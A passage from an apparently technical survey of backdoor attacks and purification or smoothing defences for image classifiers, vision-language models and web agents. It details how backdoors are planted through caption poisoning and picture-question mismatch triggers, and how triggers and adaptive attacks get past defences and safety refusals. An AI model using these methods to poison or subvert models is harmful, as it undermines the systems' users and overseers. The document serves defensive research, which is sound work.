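The method also assumes that the generator preserves the identity of the object. If an attacker makes a truck look enough like a tank to the generator, the generator may produce ten convincing views of a tank, and the vote will be unanimous for the wrong class. The reported attacks targeted only the classifier, and Brignac and colleagues leave attacks that optimise through the generator to future work. Diffusion purifiers also looked strong until researchers ran attacks of that kind.

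## Why a semantic trigger can survive smoothing

The attacks on purification and smoothing described so far do not need a backdoor. If an attacker plants a backdoor whose trigger is ordinary image content, such as a dog, a defence that preserves image content will tend to preserve the trigger too.

### Kinds of trigger

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides triggers into patches, blended patterns, transformations such as warps, and semantic triggers. The table splits semantic triggers into concrete and abstract.

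| Trigger | How it gets into the picture | Example | Semantic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The attacker pastes a small pattern over part of the picture | A random square of 2 by 2 pixels | Only if it shows something recognisable |
| Blended image | The attacker mixes a second image into the whole picture at low opacity | A cartoon at 10% opacity | Doubtful |
| Warp | The attacker shifts parts of the picture by small, smoothly varying amounts | WaNet, an attack from 2021 | No |
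| Natural object or attribute | Someone photographs it, or the attacker edits it in | A dog, a pair of sunglasses | Yes |
| Abstract concept | The scene has the property, alone or together with a question | People playing sports, a question that does not fit the picture | Yes |

Blended images are doubtful examples of semantic triggers because the second image may be recognisable by itself but not after mixing. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) test a trigger they call "Semantic Blended", which mixes a cartoon *k* into a photograph *x* to give 0.9*x* + 0.1*k*. The perturbation is 0.1(*k* − *x*), so no pixel value changes by more than about 25 grey levels. A defence that removes this faint overlay may still fail against a real object at full contrast.

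### The argument for survival

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A usable defence keeps the content that the model needs in ordinary pictures.
2. A semantic trigger is content of that kind.
3. The defence processes the picture and has no access to the planted link, which lies in the model's weights.
4. It therefore treats the trigger like the same content in any other picture, and either keeps both or damages both.

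If an attacker has trained a captioning model to add an advertisement whenever a dog appears in an image, a purifier that preserves the dog also preserves the trigger. Erasing dogs would stop the advertisement, but it would also spoil the captions of all dog photographs.

The argument is strongest for general-purpose models, such as one that captions arbitrary photographs, because they need nearly everything a person would recognise in an image. A program that only reads road signs does not need dogs in its input images, so its operator could install a purifier that regenerates only road signs and removes everything else.

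A trigger can also be narrower than the category it belongs to. Redrawing sunglasses as a different pair may stop the trigger from working if the attacker used one particular pair in training, but it does not help if the attacker has linked the output to sunglasses in general. Abbasi and colleagues cite experiments in which sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes worked as triggers under many conditions but were sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Some object triggers may well therefore fail when a purifier changes the object's appearance.

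The third premise does not hold for defences that monitor the model as well as the image. These defences may detect an abnormal response by the model to a dog even though the dog looks normal.

The argument concerns only whether the trigger stays in the picture, and not whether it still produces the attacker's output.

### What a vote does to a trigger

Suppose a smoothed classifier receives a photograph with a dog in it, and its base classifier has a backdoor triggered by dogs. In 95% of the noisy copies, the dog remains recognisable and the base classifier returns the attacker's label. The radius formula from the previous section then gives the attacker's label a certified radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(0.95), or 1.64σ. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.41.

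Like the certificates for Shadow Attack images, this one is correct but applies to a wrong label. It proves that no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.41 can restore the right label, so a light repair of the photograph before the vote will fail if it stays within that distance. Erasing the dog is a much larger change, with an ℓ2 length of about 28 if the dog covers 80 by 80 pixels and each colour value there differs from the new background by a fifth of the pixel range.

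A majority vote over purifications has the same weakness without the certificate, since it cannot cancel an effect that appears in nearly every copy.

The 95% is an assumption, but a high share is plausible. If the attacker's examples are among the noisy pictures used to train the base classifier, the classifier learns to link dogs with the label under the same kind of noise that smoothing adds at test time. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser has to keep dogs recognisable, or the system would fail on ordinary dog photographs.

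Randomised smoothing can stop some triggers, because its proof also holds for a base classifier with a backdoor. If the smoothed classifier labels the unaltered picture correctly, a trigger shorter than that picture's certified radius cannot change the label. At a strength of 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture, the pattern of one-pixel squares in *Checkerboard* has a length of 0.87. With σ = 0.5, this trigger could not change the label if the base classifier correctly labelled 96% of the noisy copies of the unaltered picture.

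The attacker can use a stronger trigger after training than during it. *Checkerboard* reports that a backdoor trained at a strength of 4/255 succeeded 37% of the time at that strength and 96% of the time at 10/255. At 10/255 the trigger's length is 2.17, which is more than 1.9, the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5.

A photograph that already contained a dog when someone took it has no unaltered original for a certificate to protect.

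### Triggers that survive without being semantic

Many triggers that survive image treatment have no meaning. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), Zeng, Park and colleagues found that many common triggers left strong high-frequency traces, which made them easy to detect. They also built smooth triggers without these traces, so trigger designers habitually use fine detail but do not need it.

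The checkerboard trigger shows how much scale matters. *Checkerboard* tested it against Gaussian blur with a kernel of 3 by 3 pixels, on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes. The attacker then switched to squares of 2 by 2 pixels and poisoned more training pictures, 100 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 650 instead of 520 on ImageNet. The second column, calculated from the kernel's weights, gives the share of the pattern's amplitude that the blur keeps:

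| Trigger and blur | Amplitude kept | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel squares, no blur | 100% | 95.7% | 83.8% |
| One-pixel squares, σ = 0.5 | 33% | 96.0% | 80.3% |
| One-pixel squares, σ = 1 or 2 | 1% or 8% | near 0% | 9.7–12.5% |
| Two-pixel squares, σ = 1 or 2 | 20% or 13% | 51.3–70.8% | 53.3–55.6% |
| Two-pixel squares, stronger when used | 20% or 13% | 98.4–99.8% | 83.8–84.4% |

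In the last row, the attacker strengthened the trigger after training, doubling its strength on CIFAR-10 and raising it by half on ImageNet. The light blur removed two thirds of the one-pixel pattern but hardly affected the attack. Stronger blur stopped the attack almost completely on CIFAR-10, until the attacker adapted.

The larger squares explain only part of the recovery, since the attacker also poisoned more pictures. Coarser squares were harder for the model to learn. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and no blur, the two-pixel version succeeded only 33.9% of the time. The attacker evidently had to accept a less efficient trigger to get one that survives blurring.

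Blur did even less in a study of large vision-language models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, planted backdoors in the model LLaVA-1.5 and compared several defences. One was zero-shot image purification (ZIP), a method from 2023 that disrupts the trigger with a simple transformation such as blurring and then restores the picture with a diffusion model. These are attack success rates on a question-answering dataset, in per cent:

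| Trigger | No defence | Gaussian blur | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Blended image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| Invisible pattern that varies with the picture | 98.8 | 98.4 | 74.2 |
| WaNet warp | 100.0 | 99.2 | 7.0 |

Some of these results are unsurprising, since blurring leaves large patches, broad areas and displaced edges in place. ZIP redraws edges instead of only softening them, which may explain why it stopped most of the WaNet attacks. WaNet's trigger, which has no recognisable content, survived blurring but mostly failed after regeneration.

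The high success rates may not all be due to surviving triggers, because pixel-based treatment may itself set off the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models with backdoors often gave the attacker's response to clean pictures after such treatment. Blurring reduced the WaNet model's score on questions about clean pictures from 68.1 to 27.5.

The backdoors were also unusually strong, because half of the 3,000 training examples contained the trigger. Yu and colleagues put the trigger in 5% of the training examples, and in their tests ZIP reduced the success rate of a patch attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 100% to 0.9%. The two studies also used different models and patches, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to the amount of poisoning.

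### Triggers that nobody adds to the picture

A natural-object trigger provides a more direct test of the argument. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, planted such triggers in captioning models without changing a single pixel:

1. They trained a small classifier to score how strongly a concept, such as "dog", is present in each training picture.
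2. They chose a threshold on the score and inserted a fixed phrase into the captions of all pictures above it.
3. They fine-tuned the model on all the pictures, with a weight on the altered captions so that a small number would be enough.

The finished model captions most pictures normally but inserts the phrase when the concept is strongly present. With LLaVA, it inserted the phrase in 95.8% to 100% of such cases on three captioning datasets. The backdoor also lowered a standard caption-quality score, from 104.8 to 97.9 on the smallest dataset and from 137.8 to 118.0 on the largest. An attentive operator might notice a drop of that size.

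As a defence, they tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it from the compressed version. This largely disabled all the triggers made of added patterns, but the concept trigger remained effective. That is what we would expect from the argument, since a good reconstruction has to keep the dog. But an autoencoder is neither randomised smoothing nor diffusion purification, so the result supports the argument only by analogy.

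A common trigger is easy to discover. If every photograph of a dog produces the phrase, the first users to submit one will discover the backdoor. A rarer concept is harder to discover, but fewer training pictures contain it, and Shen and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered a great deal. For the concept "uniform" in another model, BLIP-2, the attack succeeded 16.7% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned and 60% of the time with 2%.

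Their other attack makes a model describe cats as something else, usually another animal. During training, it suppresses the internal features that the model associates with cats, without using any pictures of cats with captions that name them. The error later appears on real photographs of cats. On the largest dataset, the word "cat" disappeared from 98.9% of the captions in which the clean model had used it, compared with 34.1% on the smallest. Purifying a photograph of a cat cannot prevent the error, because an unaltered cat is enough to trigger it.

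In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a mismatch between the picture and the question as the trigger. For example, the model returns the attacker's answer if the question mentions a red curtain but the curtain in the picture is white, and answers normally if the curtain is red. The researchers created mismatches for training by changing a word in the question or by recolouring or replacing an object in the picture.

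When the number of poisoned examples was 5% of the number of clean ones, the version with edited pictures succeeded in 91% to 99% of cases across four models and two datasets, and the version with edited questions succeeded in over 99%. These rates are generous, because a picture counted as a success if any of several mismatches worked. When the picture and question matched, the backdoor rarely activated, usually in under 1% of cases for objects but in up to 6.8% for colours.

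Models trained on edited pictures also responded to mismatches in which only the question had changed, with a success rate above 98.7%. The photograph in these cases is ordinary, so an image defence has nothing to remove. A user can also set off the backdoor by mistake. Zhong and colleagues give the examples of a child who calls a bus a car and a colour-blind person who asks about the wrong colour.

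If the attacker does edit the picture, a defence could in principle reverse the change, but coarse colour changes, such as recolouring a curtain, tend to survive both blurring and diffusion purification. Zhong and colleagues found that neither a cautionary system prompt nor further fine-tuning on 500 clean examples worked as a defence. They did not test smoothing or purification, so the claim that the mismatch would survive them is still a prediction.

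### Regenerating the picture from a description

Strong regeneration is a serious challenge to the argument, because it can replace the contents of a picture instead of filtering them. Yu and colleagues designed SemPurify to do this while preserving the picture's meaning. It works in three steps:

1. An image-tagging model lists what the picture shows, for example "clock, building, church, sky", and also produces a numerical summary of its visual features.
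2. A simple transformation, such as a blur, disrupts the trigger.
3. A text-to-image diffusion model redraws the picture, using the blurred version for its structure and the tags and features for its content.

SemPurify needs a tagging model that the attacker has not compromised, but it does not need access to the classifier, its training data or any clean examples of the task. In one example, a patch makes the classifier label a church as "dog". The patch adds two harmless tags, neither of which is "dog", so the diffusion model is not prompted to draw a dog.

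Against the faint cartoon overlay, SemPurify reduced attack success from 99.6% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, from 99.0% to 5.3% on traffic signs, and from 84.4% to 6.1% on ten ImageNet classes. Some competing defences reduced attack success further on individual datasets, but SemPurify restored the correct label more often on all three. Against WaNet, it reduced attack success to about 1% to 6%.

When Yu and colleagues removed parts of the guidance, they found a trade-off between stopping the trigger and preserving the picture. These are the results for the cartoon overlay on the ImageNet classes, in per cent:

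| Guidance for the redrawing | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.7 | 84.4 | 23.1 |
| Tags only | 56.8 | 0.3 | 60.2 |
| Visual features only | 73.4 | 7.0 | 72.6 |
| Tags and features | 79.4 | 6.1 | 77.7 |

With tags alone, the diffusion model can redraw more of the picture. The trigger then almost never works, but clean accuracy falls by 28 points. Guidance from the visual features restores much of that accuracy but also lets the attack succeed more often. Combining tags and features eases this trade-off, with better results than features alone on all three measures. Even for a faint overlay, though, the setting that removes the trigger most thoroughly also damages clean pictures most.

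SemPurify's tests do not include a natural object as the trigger. If the trigger were a dog, an accurate tagging model would list "dog" and the diffusion model would draw one. The new dog would differ from the original in fur and perhaps in pose, which might break a backdoor's link to one particular animal. A link to dogs in general should survive, because the method is designed to preserve such content. SemPurify's results are experimental and have no certificate.

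### Monitoring the model's attention

Zhang and colleagues leave the picture unchanged and alter how the model uses it. A vision-language model turns the picture and the question into small units called tokens. As it composes an answer, it gives each token a weight, called *attention*, that determines how strongly the token influences the next step. In models with backdoors, pictures containing the trigger received unusually high attention, and the question received less. When the researchers evened out the attention over the picture, the backdoor stopped working, even though every pixel of the trigger was still there.

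Their defence, CleanSight, uses this pattern as follows:

1. For each part of the attention mechanism in three middle layers, it divides the attention on the picture by the attention on the question.
2. It compares the resulting list of ratios, *s*, with the average μ and standard deviation σ for 200 clean examples. The score is the length ‖(*s* − μ)/σ‖, with each ratio scaled separately.
3. If the score exceeds that of 99% of the clean examples, it makes the later layers ignore the picture tokens with the most attention.

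CleanSight reduced attack success to below 5% for all six attacks on four datasets, usually with little effect on clean pictures. But these attacks used patches, blended images, invisible patterns and warps as triggers. A natural object used as a trigger presents two difficulties that these do not.

The 200 clean reference pictures may include some with dogs, because a natural trigger can appear in unaltered photographs. The threshold lies near the second or third highest score, so a few pictures with dogs could raise it enough to make the backdoor's response look normal. An operator who read the model's answers to those pictures might notice the attacker's phrase, but the procedure does not require this check.

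Removing the tokens is also a problem because the tokens for a dog, unlike those for a patch, may contain what the user is asking about. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model has already absorbed much of the picture's content before the pruned layers, which would limit the damage, but their evidence comes from tests with artificial triggers.

Some evidence suggests that semantic triggers also affect attention. After the poisoning by Shen and colleagues, one image token that had been neutral responded strongly to dogs. Zhong and colleagues found that their models' attention was more concentrated on the relevant region when the picture and question did not match. But a mismatch might also draw attention to the word in the question, and the ratio CleanSight uses could then stay much the same.

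Defences with access to the model can fail too. One defence tested in *Checkerboard* tries to repair the model by fine-tuning it on clean pictures while restraining its most dominant neurons. The attack still succeeded 94.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, less than a percentage point below the undefended rate. Defences that inspect the model also depend on assumptions about attacks. This one assumes that a few dominant neurons carry the backdoor.

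### Noise over the training data

Randomised smoothing can also target the step where the attacker plants the backdoor. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies the proof to the training set. The defender makes many copies of the set, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, trains a separate model on each copy and takes a vote among the models.

The mathematics barely changes. The whole training set becomes one long list of pixel values, and the attacker's changes to it have a total ℓ2 length of

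√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²)

where δ₁ is the change to the first picture, and so on. If this length is below the certified radius, the vote is the same as it would have been without those changes to the pixels. Unlike a certificate for a single picture, this one can rule out that the attacker's pixel changes during training caused the result.

The certified radius is small compared with real attacks. The checkerboard trigger at 10/255 has a length of 2.17 on each CIFAR-10 picture, so 20 poisoned pictures have a total length of √20 × 2.17, or 9.7. A unanimous vote of 1,000 certifies at most 2.46σ, as shown in the previous section, so covering this attack would require σ of about 4. That is four times the full range of pixel values, and no model could learn from pictures with that much noise. Covering even a single poisoned picture, which gave a success rate of 74% in *Checkerboard*, would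 require σ of about 0.9.

The concept backdoor of Shen and colleagues avoids this certificate. They changed captions but no pixels, so the total length above is zero. A proof based on pixel noise only compares training sets with the same captions, so it cannot show what would have happened with the original captions.

A defender can guard against altered captions or labels by dividing the training set into separate parts, training one model on each and taking a vote. Each altered example then affects only one model, and the certificate depends on the number of altered examples, whatever the trigger looks like. In the mismatch attack of Zhong and colleagues, adding 50 poisoned examples to 5,000 clean ones produced success rates of about 89% to 96% in two of the models tested. In the worst case, these examples would switch 50 votes from the correct answer to the same wrong one, reducing the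 correct answer's lead by 100. The defender would therefore need more than 100 models that would otherwise all agree, each trained on about 50 examples or fewer.

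## Purification and smoothing for vision-language models and agents

Most of the evidence so far on purification and smoothing comes from classifiers, but a vision-language model answers in free text. An encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns a picture into embeddings, and a language model uses these to answer a question about the picture. An agent built on such a model acts on the answer, for example by clicking on a product in a screenshot. Unlike the models in the previous section, the models in this one have no backdoor, so the attacker has to mislead them with the picture alone.

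Voting is harder when a model answers in free text, because a hundred noisy copies of a picture may produce a hundred differently worded answers. The right answer may also depend on a small detail, such as a price or a house number, which a defence can easily damage.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's accuracy can depend on one part of an image. In one task, the agent sees a web-shop page with five products and has to choose the one it was asked for. Blanking the photo of that product reduced accuracy to 21%, about the same as guessing. Blanking the photo of a different product left accuracy at 93.5%.

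Their other task uses TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. They let an attack change only the letters and the pixels right next to them, by at most 8/255. The attack caused wrong answers on 25 of 50 photographs, and on 32 after more steps and a restart. The first version, applied to text-free areas of the same size, succeeded on only 1 of 21.

### DiffPure-VLM: preparing the model for noise

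The Gaussian noise that purification and smoothing add can make a vision-language model less reliable. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 25 grey levels, to the pictures given to three models. Scores on a broad test of helpfulness fell by 5% to 10%. The share of toxic answers to provocative prompts rose by 2 to 9 percentage points, although the noise was not optimised as an attack.

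Their defence, DiffPure-VLM, starts by fine-tuning the model's vision encoder on about 6,500 examples, with Gaussian noise added to most of the pictures. About 2,000 of the examples teach safe behaviour, and half of those come with an unrelated picture or none, because an attacked picture often has nothing to do with the harmful request. The defence then runs each input picture through DiffPure before it reaches the model. They argue that purification turns the attacker's pattern into something close to Gaussian noise, which the fine-tuned model can tolerate.

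These are the percentages of toxic answers without purification, before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Before, clean picture | Before, noisy picture | After, clean picture | After, noisy picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5 | 57.2 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7 | 60.1 | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8 | 44.1 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Much of the improvement probably comes from the safety examples, since toxic answers also became rarer on clean pictures. The effect of the noise training is easier to see in the gap between clean and noisy pictures, which shrank for all three models. The models did not become more helpful overall, and on noisy pictures two of the three scored slightly lower on the helpfulness test after fine-tuning than before.

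Wang and colleagues report that the complete defence also considerably weakens optimised attacks of various strengths. However, their explanation fits fine perturbations better than coarse ones, which tend to survive purification. The results of Yin and colleagues also suggest that training on Gaussian noise does little to prepare a model for coarse perturbations.

### DiffCAP: choosing the noise for each picture

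DiffPure uses the same noise time for every picture. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAP*, try to add only as much noise as each picture needs. They observed that a little noise changes the embedding of an attacked picture sharply, much as Nie and colleagues observed when they blurred attacked pictures for CLIP. DiffCAP uses this as a stopping rule:

1. Add a small amount of noise and compute the picture's embedding.
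2. Compare it with the embedding from the previous step. If their cosine similarity is below 0.96, go back to the first step.
3. Otherwise, remove the noise with a diffusion model and pass the result to the vision-language model.

The threshold of 0.96 comes from adding noise to clean and attacked versions of the same pictures until the two groups' similarities were statistically indistinguishable.

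They tested the method on 500 pictures per dataset, using attacks of up to 4/255 from an attacker unaware of the defence. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5. The caption quality score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | General questions, clean | General questions, attacked |
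|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Trainable JPEG | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6 | 21.1 | 68.8 | 45.8 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 70.3 | 68.5 |

Both purifiers almost completely undid these attacks, and they differed mainly in how much they damaged the picture. With DiffPure, the model lost 44% of its correct answers to questions about text, but only 10% of those to general questions. With DiffCAP, which adds less noise, it lost 24% of its correct answers about text. DiffCAP also took about half as long, at 1.1 seconds per picture.

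Fu and colleagues support the method with a theorem derived from the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues. If the noise is strong enough relative to the perturbation, and the model still recognises noisy copies of the clean picture, most noisy copies of the attacked picture get the original label. The noise used in practice is far too weak to meet the first condition. On a 224 by 224 picture, a perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1. If the correct label gets 90% of the vote, the theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of 6.1/1.28, or about 4.8 times the full range of pixel values. DiffPure's noise in this comparison was about 0.13 of the range, and DiffCAP usually stops earlier, so the theorem does not explain the results.

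DiffCAP was also tested against attackers who knew the defence, this time with a limit of 8/255. LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA fell only from 25.1% on clean pictures to 21.7% on attacked ones, with DiffCAP applied to both. But the test covered 100 pictures per dataset and used 50 attack steps, three random draws per gradient and a rough substitute for the purifier's gradient. A similar substitute had made GDMP look much more robust than it was, so the small drop for DiffCAP may also reflect a weak attack.

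In a small test of jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), an attacked picture raised the number of prohibited answers from 16 to 24 out of 40. DiffCAP reduced that number to 14.

### Turning free text into classes

Randomised smoothing needs classes to vote on. Treating every possible sentence as its own class would spread the votes too thinly. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, therefore let a second model, the judge, sort the answers. They propose three versions:

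- The judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless.
- The answers are commands to a robot, such as opening its gripper, and the judge only corrects misspelt commands.
- The judge groups answers that mean the same thing, and the system returns one answer from the largest group.

The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture and leaves the prompt unchanged. Once each answer is classified as harmful or harmless, the usual smoothing certificate applies. If 90% of the answers to noisy copies are harmless, no change to the picture with an L2 norm below 1.28σ can make harmful answers the majority.

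The judge can make mistakes. Let *p* be the true share of harmless answers, *q* the share that the judge marks as harmless, and *e* the judge's error rate. The judge marks an answer as harmless if it is harmless and the judge is right, or if it is harmful and the judge is wrong:

*q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, and therefore *p* = (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)

With *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, *p* is 0.94. As long as *q* is above one half and *e* is below one half, the true share is at least as large as the measured one. The defender can then use *q* without knowing *e*, and the resulting radius is conservative.

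This depends on the judge making both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose that 80% of the answers are harmless, and that the judge passes 30% of the harmful ones but never rejects a harmless one. It would then mark 86% as harmless, giving a radius of 1.08σ when the true share supports only 0.84σ. The certificate would still hold for the judge's verdict, but not for whether the answers are actually harmless.

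Generating an answer takes much longer than choosing a label, so the number of noisy copies matters more. Seferis and colleagues estimate that *n* copies give this fraction of the average radius that unlimited copies would give:

1 − 1.64*z*/√*n*

Here *z* depends on the confidence level and is about 3.29 in the experiments. The formula gives 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000. In tests with LLaVA 1.6, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 gave. Certifying with 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four GPUs, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000.

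The tests used harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreaking study, with noise of σ = 0.5. At least one prompt got no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful answers. For the other prompts, the average certified radius was similar to that for image classifiers.

However, a model can refuse a harmful request without seeing the picture clearly. Few models could read a price tag through noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about 128 grey levels. Seferis and colleagues did not measure how well the model answered ordinary questions about the noisy pictures, so their results support certifying that it refuses harmful requests, but not that it reads pictures correctly.

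A 960 by 540 pixel screenshot also has about 1.6 million values, so brightening all of them by one grey level changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 4.9. This is well above 1.9, the largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies.

### A guarantee for features

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the encoder's output and leave the answer aside. They scale each embedding to length 1 and average the embeddings of many noisy copies. Let *S* be (1 + *m*)/2, where *m* is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean picture. For any perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most *d*, the similarity between the clean embedding and the averaged embedding of the attacked picture is at least

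2Φ(Φ⁻¹(*S*) − *d*/σ) − 1

If *m* = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, then *S* = 0.95, and a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75. The guaranteed similarity stays above 0.5 for perturbations up to about 0.49 long.

Ordinary encoders perform poorly on noisy images, so Xia and colleagues put a denoiser before the encoder and a second small network after it, without retraining the encoder. At σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius for a similarity of 0.5 from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP and from 0.13 to 0.51 for SigLIP 2, a similar encoder.

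A similarity of 0.5 does not guarantee any particular answer. If a system chooses from a fixed list by cosine similarity, the guarantee on similarity can be converted into a guarantee on the choice, provided that the correct option scores far enough above the others. For 50 ImageNet classes, this worked about as well as ordinary randomised smoothing, certifying 73% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 with CLIP. It worked less well for finding the right caption in a large collection, because many captions are close in meaning. With smoothing at σ = 0.25 and no attack, SigLIP 2 found the right caption for 60% of pictures, but only 21% were certified at a radius of 0.25. Free text has even more close alternatives, and the language model does not simply choose the closest one.

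For complete vision-language models, the evidence is therefore experimental. Xia and colleagues ran three attacks on LLaVA-1.5 with full access to the encoder and the added networks, and a limit of 16/255 per pixel value. Smoothing with eight noisy copies raised caption accuracy under attack from 1–3% to 63–71%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 92%. Perturbations within this limit can have an L2 length of 24 even on a 224 by 224 picture, far beyond the certified radii, so the guarantee does not explain this robustness.

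In one of their tests on classifiers, only 0.6% of pictures kept a feature similarity above 0.5 with CLIP under the strongest attack, which had an ℓ2 length of 16. The classifier still labelled 86% of pictures correctly. The attack was designed to move the features as far as possible from their original position, and most of that movement evidently did not change the predicted class. An attack designed to change the label could well cause more errors.

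### Purifiers in front of an agent

Lin and colleagues tested several purifiers on whole screenshots and photographs, with an agent built on the model Qwen3-VL-8B. Each web-shop page measures 960 by 540 pixels and shows five product cards, each with a photo of 176 by 176 pixels, a product number, a price and a rating. The attacker wants the agent to choose a particular wrong product and can change only that product's photo, by up to 64/255 per pixel value. Such changes are visible, but two people classified the altered photos at least as accurately as the clean ones. On TextVQA, the attacker can change the whole photograph by up to 8/255 per pixel value.

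Their main purifier is Divide-and-Conquer (DC), developed by some of the researchers behind FreqPure. It uses a noise time of 0.4 in the regions where the model responds most strongly and 0.2 elsewhere. Lin and colleagues reduced its denoising steps from 200 to four, which cut the time to purify a web-shop page from 46 seconds to about one without a clear loss of accuracy or robustness.

#### The cost of resizing

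Diffusion purifiers usually shrink the input to the resolution of their diffusion model, often 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking a whole web-shop page this way turns a letter 15 pixels high and 8 wide into one about 7 high and 2 wide. The alternative is to cut the page into overlapping tiles of that size, purify each at full resolution and blend the results.

On 250 TextVQA questions, DC lowered performance on clean images by 35.7 percentage points with resizing and 4.0 with tiles. On web-shop pages, where the photos are larger than the letters, the drops were 16.5 and 3.0 points. A second set of 1,000 TextVQA questions gave similar results, with drops of 41.5 and 5.9 points.

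The small accuracy loss on TextVQA also depends on voting. The loss was 4.0 points with a vote over 20 purified copies, which takes about 28 seconds at 1.4 seconds per copy if they run one after another. When the researchers instead averaged the accuracy of four separate purifications, the loss was 10.8 points. Tiles did not solve the problem for every model either. With the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DC still lowered TextVQA accuracy by about 26 points at full resolution, compared with 59 points with resizing.

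Attackers choose the parts of the page that affect the decision, so purifying only the other parts to save accuracy would leave the attack in place. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photos, clean accuracy fell about as much as when they purified the whole page.

#### Results on attacked pages

The researchers made eight perturbations for each of 60 web-shop pages, using the model but no knowledge of the defence. Five were low-frequency, and the attacker had optimised the other three to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. A defence had to withstand all eight to get full credit for a page. To compare purification with treatments that need less computation, the researchers chose settings of JPEG, colour reduction and added noise that reduced clean accuracy no more than DC did. They then repeated the test with an attacker who optimised through the defence.

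| Defence | Clean cost, in points | Robust accuracy, attacker unaware | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC on tiles | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC with more noise outside the main regions | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed noise time of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| SSNI, which estimates the noise time | 2.5 | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
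| 3 bits per colour | 3.0 | 36.7% | – |
| Noise of 8 grey levels | 2.5 | 30.0% | – |

Against the unaware attacker, DC did more than twice as well as any low-compute treatment that reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount. The gap is too large to be explained by the small sample, and it was about as large on 273 more pages showing other kinds of product. Much stronger JPEG compression, at quality 10, reached 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. DiffCAP gave hardly any protection. Without a defence, at least one of the eight perturbations fooled the agent on 43 of the 60 pages.

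DiffCAP did better on TextVQA, where the changes were smaller. Robust accuracy was 22.8% without a defence, 60.6% with DiffCAP and 87.6% with DC. JPEG at quality 20 gave 66.9%, but this fell to 57.1% when the researchers added an attack optimised for a range of JPEG qualities that included 20. Part of JPEG's apparent robustness had therefore come from testing it against attacks prepared for lighter compression.

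The adaptive attack ran for 60 steps and computed exact gradients through the purifier, with two random draws per step. SSNI and DiffCAP were tested against it on only 20 pages. The purifier figures in the last column are all upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. In a check on 20 pages, increasing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered the fixed-noise purifier's accuracy by 15 points, but DC's by only 2.5. This check is hard to reconcile with the main result, because DC's accuracy after 60 steps was 97.5% on those 20 pages but 57.5% on all 60 pages. Either those 20 pages were unusually easy or the check counted success differently.

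#### What the noise estimator misses

SSNI sets the noise for each tile according to how adversarial the tile appears. A low-frequency perturbation hardly affects this estimate. On the attacked photos, it raised the estimated noise time by only about 1%, although the perturbation was large enough to see. Lin and colleagues explain that the estimator treats such a perturbation as ordinary picture content.

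The estimate was also too low. A fixed noise time of 0.175, which lowers clean accuracy by exactly as much as SSNI does, gave a robust accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. DiffCAP's stopping rule had a similar weakness. The researchers tried five versions with different encoders and thresholds, and none exceeded 35%. DC's extra noise in selected regions made no clear difference. Methods that base the strength of purification on signs of an attack may therefore add too little noise to the very pictures that need it.

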